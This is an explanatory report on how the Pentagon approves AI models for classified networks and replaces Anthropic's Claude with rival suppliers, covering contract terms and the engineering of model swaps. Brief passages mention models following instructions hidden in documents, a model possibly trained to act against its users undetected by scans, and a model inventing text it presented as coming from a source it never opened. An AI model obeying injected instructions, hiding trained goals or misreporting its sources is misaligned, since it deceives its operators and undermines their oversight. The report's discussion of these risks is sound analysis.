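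## What must a model pass before it runs on a classified network?

Even with a Pentagon contract, a rival model needed two approvals before it could do classified work on a Secret network. One official had to accept the security of the cloud service hosting it, and another had to accept the risk of using it for a particular job. Officials can reuse much of what they have already approved, so a replacement for Claude did not need an entirely new review, but units working towards the September deadline still needed both approvals.

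The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which runs the Pentagon's shared networks, writes the rules for cloud services. Its *Cloud Service Provider (CSP) Security Requirements Guide (SRG)* (2025) sets requirements for the companies that sell these services. Its *Cloud Computing Mission Owner Security Requirements Guide* (2025) sets requirements for "mission owners", the military offices that run their own systems on a rented cloud. Both apply the Risk Management Framework, the Pentagon's general method for judging whether a system is secure enough to use, which DoD (2022) reissued as a department-wide instruction.

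### The Impact Levels, and "Level 7"

| Level | Data it covers | Provider's staff with access | Separation from other customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Public information, and unclassified data that needs little protection | Any nationality | None beyond the ordinary commercial service |
| 4 | Controlled unclassified information, which the law or government policy protects | No foreign persons | By software |
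| 5 | More sensitive controlled information, and unclassified national security systems | No foreign persons | Separate hardware from customers outside the federal government |
| 6 | Classified information up to Secret | US citizens only | A closed environment on dedicated hardware |

The numbering has gaps because DISA once had six levels and later merged levels 1 and 3 into the others, as FedScoop's *DISA releases new cloud security requirement guide* reported.

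The requirements increase most between Level 5 and Level 6. A Level 6 service needs its own machines in a building approved for classified work, and users normally reach it through SIPRNet, the military's network for Secret information. DISA expects the service to be a close copy of the provider's commercial one. A company with a successful Level 5 product may therefore have to rebuild it at another site with different staff.

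DISA's scale stops at Level 6. Its guides leave work above Secret to other policies and mention only that the intelligence agencies have approved cloud services of their own. The War Department's 1 May announcement, *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, promised AI from eight companies on both "Impact Level 6 (IL6) and Impact Level 7 (IL7)" networks but did not define Level 7. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI on its classified* (2026) called Level 7 "a semi-official term" for the most highly classified systems. Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI on classified* (2026) said only that it supports "highly restricted data".

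This most likely means Top Secret networks and anything more restricted. Models that run there also need approval, but DISA's published procedure covers only Level 6 and below, so it doesn't show who approves them or what they check.

### Two signatures

The first document to be signed is a provisional authorisation. DISA's authorising official signs it on behalf of the Pentagon's chief information officer, after assessors have checked that a cloud service is secure enough for data at a given level. The authorisation covers a specific service, not the company that sells it. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, has separate approvals for separate sets of data centres. It says its ordinary US regions are approved at Level 2, its GovCloud at Levels 4 and 5, and its Secret Region at Level 6.

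The second signature is on the authority to operate, which covers a particular system and use. An authorising official in the mission owner's part of the military signs it. DISA can judge whether a cloud keeps intruders out, but it doesn't know what an office in Hawaii will put there, how many people will log in, or what happens to an operation if the system fails. The mission owner's official is supposed to know these things, and accepts the risk on the organisation's behalf.

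News coverage of the May agreements blurred the difference between an agreement and an approval. Breaking Defense reported that the eight companies' AI was "now approved" for Levels 6 and 7. The War Department had claimed less. It said that it had entered into agreements and that the companies would "provide resources to deploy" their products. It gave no date for when anyone could use them, and a Pentagon spokesperson said some companies were still finalising their contracts. An agreement lets the approval work begin or continue, but it doesn't show whether either official has signed.

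### One model's route to a Secret network

Suppose an Army intelligence office wants to use a newly released commercial model to summarise Secret reports, inside an application a contractor has built. The office first determines the sensitivity level of its data, which is Level 6 in this case. It then writes a business case, in which it must consider DISA's own cloud services, and chooses a cloud with a provisional authorisation at that level.

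Approval takes much longer if the office wants a cloud that has no authorisation. Some part of the Pentagon must sponsor the service. An accredited outside assessor tests it, DISA's staff review the results and write up the risk, and DISA's official decides whether to authorise it. At Level 6, the Pentagon's counterintelligence and security agency must also clear the building, which it can do only once the provider has a contract involving classified work. This requirement is circular for newcomers, and DISA acknowledges that they cannot get a Level 6 authorisation before they are awarded such a contract. An AI developer can avoid most of this by putting its model on another company's approved cloud, as Anthropic did with Amazon and Palantir.

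Staff must next move the model's files onto the classified network. These are mostly the model's weights, the numbers adjusted during training, along with the software that runs them. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, fills a terabyte, and nobody can download it from inside the Secret network. To move software onto an isolated network, staff usually collect the files on an unclassified machine and scan them for malware. They then carry the files over on an approved drive or send them through a cross-domain solution, a guarded gateway that passes only inspected data between networks of different classification. After the transfer, they compute a digital fingerprint of each file and compare it with the developer's to check that nothing changed.

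The scan matters because some model file formats can hold executable code as well as numbers. But it can't show how the model will behave, because behaviour is spread across all the weights and no scanner can determine it from them. If Anthropic had trained Claude to act against the military's wishes, as Michael feared, a malware scan would not have detected this. Isolation prevents the developer from changing the model later, but it also cuts off the error reports that help the developer find faults.

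Testers then compare the installed system with a long list of security requirements on matters such as passwords, logging and encryption, and grade each weakness they find. A Category I weakness could let an attacker cause an immediate loss of secrecy, accuracy or service, while a Category III weakness only makes a protective measure less effective. A language model may also follow instructions hidden in a document, a weakness that most older software lacks. Testers therefore have reason to check which files the application lets the model read and whether the model's answers can trigger any action.

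Encryption can add a delay. The office must control the keys that unlock its stored data. If it wants to use the cloud provider's key service, the National Security Agency must first evaluate that service, which takes at least three months. An office can avoid the wait by choosing a cloud whose key service is already approved.

The system must then connect to SIPRNet through a checkpoint called an internal cloud access point. A cloud newly built on military premises can connect for trials under an interim authority to test before it has full approval. The Army's authorising official then reads the results alongside DISA's file on the cloud. The official may demand further protections and, if satisfied, signs the authority to operate.

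After approval, the cloud provider must scan for vulnerabilities every month and undergo an assessment every year. DISA passes the findings to the offices that use the service. The provider must give 30 days' notice of any significant change, and an assessor checks the service again after the change. DISA's official can revoke the authorisation if the provider makes a risky change without approval.

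Under DISA's test, a new version of a model counts as a significant change if it is likely to affect the system's security, which depends on what the model does. A new model that only returns text, in the same application and on the same machines, may need a fairly short review. One that can run code or operate other programs should get a longer review because it gives an attacker more to exploit. Either way, staff have to bring in and test a complete new set of files, so users on classified networks will often have an older model than the public does.

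### Where the model fits

A model is authorised as part of the system it runs in. Neither of DISA's two signatures is for a model alone, though officials and reporters often describe a model as "approved at Level 6". If a cloud provider offers the model as a ready-made service, the provisional authorisation for that service covers it. If a contractor or a military office installs the model on rented machines, it becomes part of their application, and the authority to operate covers it.

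A military office that rents bare computing power must secure everything above the hardware, including the operating system and the application. If it buys finished software instead, the provider handles most of that work, and the office mainly controls user accounts and the rules for use.

Claude's history shows why "approved at Level 6" is an imprecise description of a model. Claude ran in Palantir's Level 6 environment from November 2024 but received authorisation for Levels 4 and 5 only in June 2025. DISA automatically grants the lower levels to a service that passes at a higher one, so this order would be odd if officials approved models themselves. It makes sense if the two approvals covered different services that contained the same family of models.

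### What officials can reuse

Any part of the Pentagon may use a cloud that has DISA's provisional authorisation without reassessing it. Applications built on that cloud inherit its protections, so nobody has to show again for each application that the building is guarded and the server room is locked. The Pentagon can also issue an enterprise authority to operate, which lets every component use a shared cloud service under one approval.

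Replacing Claude takes much less work when the new model runs on the same approved cloud and inside the same application, because officials can concentrate on the model and the parts of the application that changed to fit it. In Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, a source close to Palantir said it was "simple to swap out the models and to install new ones". Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official now at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), warned in the same article that software changes at the Pentagon can be "excruciating", and that even installing Microsoft Office takes months. They can both be right, because the Palantir source was describing the installation, and most of the months Kahn had in mind come before it.

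Reuse also has limits. An authority to operate signed within the Air Force does not cover the Navy, and a Level 5 approval never counts as a Level 6 one. A software service built on an approved cloud still needs its own provisional authorisation, because the software can have flaws that the cloud lacks. When a company builds a copy of its commercial cloud on a military base, assessors must reassess everything that differs at the new site.

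Shared approvals bring savings, but they can also spread mistakes. If assessors miss a flaw in a widely used cloud, it reaches every office that relied on their work. DISA warns its assessors to examine civilian agencies' approvals carefully, because those agencies may have accepted risks that the military should not. If a cloud loses its authorisation, the services built on it may lose theirs too.

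### ChatGPT's wait to join GenAI.mil

The recent example of the process with the clearest dates is for unclassified work. On 9 February 2026, OpenAI announced that it would add a version of ChatGPT to the Pentagon's GenAI.mil portal (OpenAI, *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil*, 2026). In mid-June it expected the launch in "early July" (Konkel and Kelley, *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in 'early July', OpenAI says*, 2026). ChatGPT went live there on 31 August, nearly seven months after the announcement and about eight weeks later than OpenAI had expected.

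Tucker (2026), in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*, reported that the launch followed "months of security testing". The testing accounts for some of the wait, but nobody has publicly explained why the July date slipped. The cause could be a problem found in testing or ordinary trouble with connecting the product or settling its terms, and outsiders can't tell which.

ChatGPT and Grok, which joined the portal the same day, had both cleared Level 5 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*). Staff could use ChatGPT with controlled unclassified information, for work such as planning, logistics and administration, but could not put a Secret report into it. The launch therefore did nothing to replace Claude in Maven, although it came in the last weeks of the phase-out and could easily be mistaken for part of it.

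Andrew Mapes, then the Pentagon's acting principal deputy chief digital and AI officer, told Federal News Network that the Pentagon planned to extend GenAI.mil to Levels 6 and 7, which are classified, and add models there. Those versions would need their own approvals. Even with a large company, a willing customer, an existing portal and a lower level of security, ChatGPT's arrival missed OpenAI's own forecast by two months. The ChatGPT dates can't be used to predict how long the classified approvals would take, or to show when OpenAI's models reached classified networks by some other route.

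### Attempts to speed up approval

Pentagon officials had been unhappy with the approval process for years. In 2025 they spent months promising to "blow up" the Risk Management Framework, according to MeriTalk's *DOD unveils new cybersecurity risk management construct*. That September they announced a replacement, the Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct, which has five phases: design, build, test, onboard and operations.

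The Pentagon's new risk framework changes less than promised. The DoD CIO's *Cyber Security Risk Management Construct* includes a chart that matches the new phases to the old framework's steps, and every step is still there. "Authorize" is now part of the onboarding phase, so an official still has to sign the authority to operate. The Pentagon wants to change the work around that signature. The DoD CIO's *Cyber Security Risk Management Construct Strategic Tenets* call for more automation, constant monitoring and better training for the people who run the process. Under the old framework, staff often treated the authority to operate as the end of the job, Shery Thomas, a Navy IT officer, told GovCIO Media & Research for *New DOW Cyber Construct Aims for ‘Machine-Speed’ Defense*. They are now supposed to keep checking the system for as long as it runs.

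An older reform, the continuous authority to operate, goes further. Under the DoD CIO's *cATO Evaluation Criteria*, officials approve a team's whole process for building software, including its standard tools and tests, and the team can then release updates without a new approval each time. A similar Marine Corps arrangement, Operation StormBreaker, releases updates that would once have waited months, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *DOD Advances DevSecOps, ATO Reform to Speed Mission-Ready Software*. Its users are in Marine Corps Community Services, which runs shops and family programmes on bases, so its success is only modest evidence that the approach would work for classified intelligence.

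Continuous approval suits a contractor's application better than the model inside it. The team that writes the application can test each small change and see what it altered. But the team did not train the model, and a new version may answer thousands of questions differently for reasons the team cannot trace. The Pentagon could reasonably let Palantir update its own screens and connections under continuous approval but review each new model separately.

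These reforms may also miss the worst delays. CSET's *Outpaced* concluded that more than a decade of reform had left the first half of the military's software approval process almost untouched, and that this half takes the most time for new software. Under the Level 6 rules, for example, a new supplier may spend months finding a sponsor, winning a contract and getting a building cleared before anyone tests its software, and faster scanning won't shorten any of that.

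Supporters of faster approval argue that delay is a security risk. A system keeps its known flaws while it waits for paperwork, and an authorisation based on last year's documents may describe a system that has since changed. David Raley of Marine Corps Community Services told GovCIO Media & Research that "agility and speed can often represent security". This is a strong argument for speeding up repairs to software already in use, but a weaker one for admitting a new product, which has no flaws on the network to repair until it is installed.

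The sharpest public objection was to a change in a related programme. In July 2026 the Pentagon dropped a plan to require independent certification of the cybersecurity of contractors' own computers, and said it would rely on their self-assessments during a 60-day review (Wakeman, 2026, *Pentagon halts Phase 2 of cybersecurity certification program, launches 60-day ‘reform’ review*). Katie Arrington, who was the Pentagon's chief information officer when it designed the 2025 construct, argued that this was no time to loosen the standard (Arrington, 2026, *CMMC Works. Now let’s sharpen it*).

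That programme protects sensitive unclassified information held by contractors and does not decide what runs on SIPRNet. But Arrington's position shows where supporters of reform disagree. She had wanted constant checking to replace a document that officials sign and file. Letting companies vouch for themselves also saves time, but it does so by removing the outside check.

### What a security approval leaves untested

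DISA assesses whether data stay secret, whether anyone can tamper with them, and whether the service is available when users need it. Its assessments do not measure whether a model's answers are right. A model that regularly confused two Iranian towns with similar names could still meet every requirement for passwords, encryption and cleared staff.

Even the availability check is limited. DISA looks at how dependable a cloud service is, but a service with a poor result can still get an authorisation. A mission owner who can't tolerate an outage has to write that requirement into the contract.

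The military component that uses a model is responsible for checking its performance. DoW's *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), an instruction Davies signed on 31 August 2026, made this duty more explicit. It requires each component to assess the risks of every AI capability for its intended use. The component must confirm that performance benchmarks are good enough before deployment and keep monitoring them afterwards, according to *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026). Teams that write software with AI must also record which models and versions they used. If they had kept such records from the start, the Pentagon would have known where Claude had helped to write its code.

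Benchmarks chosen for one model can miss the mistakes of the next. Kahn told Scientific American that she worried about automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much, early in the change. Analysts who had used Claude for months had learned which answers to check twice. They would keep looking for Claude's errors while its replacement made different ones, which the security file would not identify.

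The instruction took effect on 8 September, three weeks before the deadline for removing Claude. The Pentagon had begun testing the rival models six months earlier.

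## Who supplies the replacement models, and on what terms?

Eight companies have agreements to put AI on the Pentagon's classified networks. Three of them, OpenAI, Google and xAI, make the main candidates to replace Claude. All three accepted contracts that let the military use their models for any lawful purpose, which Anthropic had refused to do. The contracts' other terms differ, and by early March OpenAI's included a written limit on surveillance much like the one Anthropic had wanted.

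### The agreements of 1 May

On 1 May 2026 the War Department announced agreements with OpenAI, Google, SpaceX, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services (AWS), Oracle and Nvidia. Some reports count only seven companies because the department's first release that morning left out Oracle. Michael's office added Oracle in a post on X a few hours later, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026). The release on the department's website now names all eight.

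The maker of Grok appears under several names. Elon Musk's xAI signed the original Pentagon award in 2025, but SpaceX has since absorbed xAI, so the May list includes SpaceX instead. Vincent calls the supplier of the Pentagon's version Starshield AI.

The eight companies do different jobs. OpenAI, Google and SpaceX develop frontier models. Microsoft, AWS and Oracle are on the list mainly as cloud hosts, which rent out the machines that models run on. Oracle (2026) described its agreement as one for "classified cloud networks". Google also runs a large cloud business, so it could host its own models. Nvidia designs the chips that most large models need and publishes some models of its own. The department did not list the products each company would supply, so this grouping is based on their main businesses.

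Reflection is the most unusual of the suppliers. The young, Nvidia-backed company had not released a model to the public when Senator Elizabeth Warren asked Hegseth in July why the Pentagon had chosen it. Part of the reason may be that the Pentagon wanted "open source" suppliers as well as companies with proprietary models. Michael told CNBC this on the day of the announcement and called it a new effort for the department. Developers of open models publish the weights, so the Pentagon could keep a copy and retrain it without asking anyone. The developer would then have little practical means of enforcing limits on the model's use.

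The department did not disclose what, if anything, it would pay. In her letter, Warren (2026) asked for the full text of all eight agreements and an explanation of any differences between them, and set a deadline of 20 July. The contract documents that have since become public came from a Freedom of Information Act lawsuit by the news outlet The Intercept, and the government blacked out large parts of them.

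### When each model maker signed

OpenAI, Google and xAI had all agreed to classified work before May, with xAI the first to do so. On 23 February, four days before Trump's order against Anthropic, a defence official confirmed that xAI had signed an agreement for Grok, according to Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026). xAI accepted the "all lawful use" standard.

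The Pentagon had reopened talks with OpenAI "with a new sense of urgency", but one of Axios's sources said the company was "not close" to a deal at that point. Late on 27 February, hours after Trump's order, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced an agreement, according to *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic's* (Bloomberg Government, 2026). The contract amendment has the same date, according to *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026), which describes documents The Intercept obtained. OpenAI says it had held back from classified work because its safeguards were not ready.

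Google followed two months later. On 27 April it amended its existing Pentagon contract to make Gemini available on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose", according to Tom's Hardware. Google had left Project Maven in 2018, but in 2025 it dropped its ban on AI for weapons and surveillance. It still turns down some Pentagon work. In February, after an internal ethics review, it withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms.

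Signing a contract did not by itself give analysts access to a model, and neither the companies nor the Pentagon published when each model became usable on classified networks or named the versions. The best evidence comes from Michael's remarks to reporters on 10 September. He said that all the Maven and Palantir work had moved off Claude "months ago" and that Maven's users had tried newer versions of ChatGPT as well as Grok. According to Vincent, he mentioned Gemini only as an example of a model that might fall behind its rivals, so it is unclear whether anyone was using it in Maven by then.

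If Michael's "months ago" is right, ChatGPT may have reached Maven before it opened on the unclassified GenAI.mil on 31 August.

### The published terms

OpenAI has published several clauses of its contract. Google's terms are known from press reports, chiefly by the technology news site The Information. xAI's classified contract remains secret, except for the standard xAI accepted.

| Subject | OpenAI | Google | xAI |
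|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted use | All lawful purposes | Any lawful government purpose | All lawful use |
| Surveillance of Americans | No deliberate domestic surveillance, including with purchased data | Contract says Gemini should not do mass domestic surveillance without appropriate human oversight | Not published |
| Autonomous weapons | Model may not direct them independently where law or policy requires human control | Contract says Gemini should not be used for them without appropriate human oversight | Not published |
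| Safety filters | OpenAI says it keeps full discretion | Google helps adjust them at the government's request | Not published |
| Company staff | Cleared engineers work with the military, with safety researchers involved | Not published | Not published |

OpenAI's contract also limits where the model runs. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a "cloud-only deployment", with no models on "edge devices", which are computers in the field, such as the one inside a drone. OpenAI runs what it calls a safety stack around the model. The stack includes classifiers, smaller programs that check for forbidden uses. OpenAI says it can update the classifiers and use them to verify for itself that the military keeps to the limits.

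If the network is cut off from the internet, OpenAI would presumably need people with access to the network to do this. The February amendment provides for company engineers to help military staff install and use the system, and Biddle found that they may work at combatant commands and in "warfighting support settings". The government blacked out the whole "System Oversight" section of the same document, so outsiders can't check whether the contract gives OpenAI the discretion the company says it has.

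Google's reported terms leave the company less control. The contract denies it any right to "control or veto lawful government operational decision-making", according to eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’*. More than 600 employees signed a letter to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, before the deal. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, wrote that he had spent two months trying to prevent the deal, Fortune (2026) reported. He called its limits "aspirational language with no legal restrictions".

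His criticism fits the reported wording. A contract that says a model "should not" do something states an intention, and a company with no veto would struggle to enforce it by refusing. The phrase about human oversight may also permit mass surveillance as long as a person supervises it, depending on how a lawyer reads the sentence. Google's spokesperson said the company remained committed to the principle that AI should not be used for either purpose without appropriate human oversight, which is ambiguous in the same way.

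According to Fortune, OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon accepted terms similar to Google's. The terms are similar in permitting lawful use, but Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) reported that Google's contract was more permissive than OpenAI's. OpenAI had asked the Pentagon to offer its terms to every AI company, so either the Pentagon did not offer them to Google in full, or Google agreed to looser ones.

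### How OpenAI's terms changed

OpenAI's first published surveillance clause was weak. It required the Pentagon to obey the Fourth Amendment and several surveillance laws when handling private information, and it banned "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. That wording could have allowed a monitoring programme with some constraints. The clause also did not address the bulk data that the government can legally buy, which was Amodei's main example of why existing law was not enough.

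Critics objected to the wording and to how little of the contract OpenAI had released. Within days Altman said the company had negotiated stricter terms, according to The Intercept (2026). On 2 March OpenAI published the addition, which bars the military from intentionally using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans and expressly covers tracking them with "commercially acquired" personal information.

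OpenAI also said it had been assured that Pentagon intelligence agencies "like the NSA" (the National Security Agency) would not use its services without a new agreement. If the assurance covers all such agencies, the Defense Intelligence Agency and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency would also need one. This restriction leaves a substantial gap, because intelligence analysis was one of Claude's main uses. Intelligence staff at a combatant command could still use OpenAI's models, because a command is not an intelligence agency.

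The revised clause comes close to Anthropic's limit on surveillance, but a few words weaken it. The ban applies to "intentional" and "deliberate" surveillance and begins with the phrase "consistent with applicable laws". Suppose an analyst uses the model to search a purchased database of phone locations for foreign agents, and it sorts through millions of Americans' records. The Pentagon could argue that it did not deliberately monitor any of those Americans. Warren asked Hegseth whether the eight agreements allow such incidental surveillance.

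The Pentagon accepted a written limit on surveillance that appears to go further than the law. Hegseth had ordered in January that suppliers must not bar any legal use, and buying Americans' data is legal. OpenAI says the Pentagon already considers mass domestic surveillance illegal, so the new clause only makes explicit that lawful use does not include it. On that view the Pentagon conceded nothing. But it could have said the same about Anthropic's limit, and it signed the formal finding against Anthropic on 3 March, the day after OpenAI published the change. The surveillance wording alone therefore does not explain why the Pentagon gave OpenAI a contract and banned Anthropic. The limit on weapons, or the Pentagon's distrust of Anthropic, must have mattered more. Warren also asked whether the Pentagon had offered other companies terms that it did not offer Anthropic.

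The two companies differ more on weapons. Anthropic wanted no use of Claude in fully autonomous weapons for now, whatever the law allowed. OpenAI's contract bars its model from independently directing such weapons only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. The Pentagon's rule, Directive 3000.09, requires designers to let commanders exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not define what level is appropriate, and, as Warren pointed out, no law prohibits the Pentagon from using lethal autonomous weapons.

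The Pentagon could also rewrite its policy. OpenAI says its contract refers to the laws and policies "as they exist today", so later changes would not loosen the limits. The published text only partly supports this. It gives a date for Directive 3000.09, but cites the directive for its rules on testing weapons. The clause on human control has no date, and the surveillance statutes are listed only with the years Congress first passed them, though Congress has since amended them.

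OpenAI relies more on the cloud-only rule. It argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on board, which the contract does not allow. That argument is persuasive for a drone that has to keep flying after an enemy jams its radio link, but less so for a weapon that stays connected, because a model on a distant server could pick a target and send the coordinates. For that kind of weapon, OpenAI has to depend on its safety stack, its staff and the clause on human control.

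### Are the replacements unrestricted?

The Pentagon said it wanted models it could use without a supplier's restrictions, but its use of the replacements may still be limited. The new suppliers rely to differing degrees on bans in the contract, on the law, and on refusals trained into the model.

A contractual ban matters most when it covers something the law allows. OpenAI's clause on purchased data is the clearest example in the replacement contracts. OpenAI says it could terminate the agreement if the military broke this clause. It would have to discover the breach first, so its access to the classified system is very important. Anthropic had two such bans but could not see the military's prompts.

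A promise to obey existing law adds less, because the military must obey the law with or without a contract. The promise does give the company a reason to end the deal if officials break it. The limits also change with the law. If Congress banned a use, every "lawful use" contract would exclude it without a new negotiation. Congress was far from doing so in late April, Axios reported. One advocacy group, Americans for Responsible Innovation, wanted a "five-second rule" for AI weapons, arguing that a person with less than five seconds can only rubber-stamp the machine's choice.

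Refusals trained into a model take effect without a lawyer or a monitor, even on an isolated network. But the model lacks information about whether an officer has legal authority for a request, so it may refuse a lawful order to plan a strike and then help with unlawful surveillance because each step looks like ordinary data sorting. A developer can also place separate filters around the model, which can be changed without retraining it.

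The Pentagon has tried to reduce model refusals. Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, reported on a version of OpenAI's contract that called for a model with "minimal refusal rates". A separate document, which both sides signed on 6 February, indicated that OpenAI had agreed to that version. But OpenAI's spokesperson says the Pentagon proposed the language in a draft, OpenAI rejected it, and the final contract leaves it out.

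A Justice Department lawyer told The Intercept that the document was the signed contract. Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer withdrew that confirmation and said the Pentagon needed more time to look into it. The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and the government had not marked any of the documents as drafts. The Intercept is also suing OpenAI over copyright, but its reporting here is based on documents the government released. OpenAI says the Pentagon proposed the clause, so there is little doubt that the Pentagon wanted it, but it is still unclear whether OpenAI ever accepted it.

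The clause may have concerned the unclassified product, ChatGPT for GenAI.mil. The two sides signed the document three days before OpenAI announced that product and three weeks before they signed their classified agreement. OpenAI says that for classified work it will not supply models without safety training or with their "guardrails off".

In its February post, OpenAI criticised other AI companies for reducing their models' guardrails and relying on usage policies, which is roughly what Anthropic had done with Claude Gov. If OpenAI's description of its contract is accurate, the Pentagon now has a supplier with more practical control over its model than Anthropic had. Michael had warned that Anthropic might change Claude in the middle of an operation. Anthropic could not do that, but OpenAI says it can update its classifiers while the military is using the system.

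Some of the replacements come with restrictions. OpenAI's contract has at least one ban that goes beyond the law, along with filters the company says it controls. Google's contract has a statement of intent, and filters that the government can ask Google to change. For Grok, the public record shows no limit except the law, though xAI may have trained the model to refuse some requests.

### Why the Pentagon wants several suppliers

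The Pentagon has reasons for using several companies that are separate from its quarrel with Anthropic. In his CNBC interview, Michael called it "irresponsible" to rely on any one partner, and in September he said that the leading model changes every month or even every week. He also found that the models had different strengths and that speed mattered more for some missions than for others. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, also described using several companies as a priority when Google signed, according to Tom's Hardware.

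The department calls the danger "vendor lock", meaning that a customer can't leave a supplier without great cost or disruption. The Pentagon was in that position with Claude in February. With two or three models already running, it could drop one after a dispute, a security flaw or a bankruptcy and keep working.

Having several suppliers also gives the Pentagon more leverage in negotiations, because it can turn to another company if one insists on a restriction. The companies are competing partly on how few limits they set. Warren cited a New York Times report that officials hoped the May agreements would push Anthropic to accept "any lawful use", which she saw as a misuse of the other contracts.

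The first drawback of using several models is the approval work, which grows with every model and every new version. If an office uses three models for one task and takes two new versions of each per year, it has to complete six rounds of testing a year, compared with two for a single model. Even on the unclassified GenAI.mil, ChatGPT and Grok arrived almost nine months after Gemini, although officials had said at launch that other models would soon follow.

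With several models, analysts also have to learn which one suits a task and what mistakes each tends to make. The contracts set different rules, so a use allowed with Grok might break the agreement with OpenAI. Someone has to track those rules and decide which model handles each request. Warren asked Hegseth how the Pentagon makes that choice and what tests it runs to compare the accuracy of different companies' models.

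Adding models doesn't help much if the software around them is poor. The War Department said in May that GenAI.mil's users had deployed hundreds of thousands of agents. But in September, after ChatGPT and Grok were added to the portal, one official told Vincent that he could not build agents there or connect the portal to his email. He paid for Claude at home, where he could finish in 20 minutes what took him four hours on government systems. This is one person's experience, on the unclassified side.

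The Pentagon is also less independent than a list of eight companies suggests. Nvidia is on the list, backs Reflection, and makes the chips that run much of the industry's AI. Rival models may sit on the same company's cloud, and a failure there could take them all down. In Maven, officers reach ChatGPT and Grok through Palantir's software, as they once reached Claude. The Pentagon can now change models more easily, but it still depends on Palantir to connect the new one to everything else.

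## How is Claude removed from software built around it?

Installing another model in Claude's place on a classified network takes minutes, according to Scientific American, but adapting the software built around Claude takes much longer. Developers write an application's instructions and checks while testing them on one model, so the application relies on how that model behaves and may break when another is substituted, even one that is just as capable.

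The way the Pentagon used Claude made it easier to remove. Lauren Kahn, the former Pentagon official, described Claude in March as more like a chatbot than an agent free to act on its own. It sat on top of existing software, appeared only in certain places, and wasn't connected to anything that could fire a weapon. Engineers could therefore replace it in one place at a time, and a person would usually read a bad answer before acting on it.

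### What depends on the model

Changing the model can disrupt any step in how an application handles a request. When an analyst asks for a summary of the past day's reports about a port, for example, the application adds a prompt that its developers wrote in advance, which tells the model which sources to use and how to lay out its answer. A search tool finds the relevant reports, and the model may send commands to other tools, such as one that looks up a ship. The application then extracts the names and coordinates from the reply and puts them on a map.

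How much code has to change depends on what the model is connected to. In *When the Model Retires*, Kim (2026) searched the code-sharing site GitHub for changes developers made after OpenAI, Anthropic or Google announced a model's retirement. The table gives the median change for 3,931 replacements of models that had already shut down.

| What the software does | Share of replacements | Files changed | Lines added |
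|---|---|---|---|
| Sends prompts and uses the replies | 78% | 2 | 6 |
| Lets the model use other tools | 13% | 5 | 63 |
| Searches documents for the model | 8% | 7 | 155 |
| Uses a model given extra training for the task | 2% | 14 | 693 |

These are public projects, many of them small, so the figures can't be used to predict the work inside Maven. But they suggest that software with document search, which Maven has, takes far more work than software that only sends prompts. In 94% of cases developers had typed the model's name directly into the program instead of a settings file, and about a quarter had to change it in three or more files.

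A careful replacement would take more work than Kim's figures indicate. Only 8% of the developers who named their new model had switched to another company's model, as the Pentagon had to. Fewer than one in twenty mentioned a set of tests when describing the change, so most seem to have just changed the model name in their software.

Output formats cause some of the most obvious failures. An application that expects only a date and a pair of coordinates can fail to read a reply that opens with a friendly sentence. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (Casey, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) describes replacing Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, in a question-answering system that handles 5.3 million chats a month. The team rejected two of OpenAI's open-weight models that could not reliably produce the required XML format, which labels each part of a text. Alibaba's Qwen3-32B had similar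 trouble until the team added a few correct examples to the prompt.

A format setting can also cut the model off from its tools without anyone noticing. In *Fidelity Is Not Enough*, Ye and Lin (2026) tested software at the chipmaker Infineon that finds specifications in component data sheets and requires the model to answer in a fixed format. With Claude, the requirement applied only to the final reply, so Claude could open and search the data sheet first. On the server running Qwen, the same setting applied from the first word, so Qwen could not send the command to open the data sheet. Qwen still gave the right value, but it also invented text and presented it as coming from the data sheet.

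The usual check compared only the values, so Qwen passed. A person found the fault by reading a log of the tools each model used. The same software had six such problems across three model families, and two produced no error message. In an intelligence application, a fault like this could produce citations to reports the model never read, so engineers need to check which documents the model opened as well as what it wrote.

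Document search may need little change if developers kept it separate from the model. *Frustratingly Easy Agentic RAG via Portable Skills* (2026) describes a customer-support system in which separate parts find the articles, write the answer and check it, so developers can change the model without rebuilding the search. But instructions that run on any model may not work equally well on all of them. *SkVM* (2026) reports that results from the same written instructions varied widely among three models, and that the software around a model made about as much difference as the model did. A model's good results in another company's application are therefore weak evidence that it will perform well in Maven.

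New safety filters, such as the classifiers OpenAI says it runs, can produce replies that the old application wasn't designed to handle. If a filter blocks a request, the application has to detect this and tell the user. Kim found programs that had presented errors as answers after a model was retired, including one for identifying dog breeds that returned "Golden Retriever" every time.

Stored tests can also mislead engineers. If developers saved Claude's old answers as the correct ones, a good answer from the new model may fail because it is worded differently. Power users who built the most customised workflows are the most exposed to the change, according to Scientific American. Some of their prompts may be in personal notes, where a search of the software would miss them.

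### How well prompts carry over

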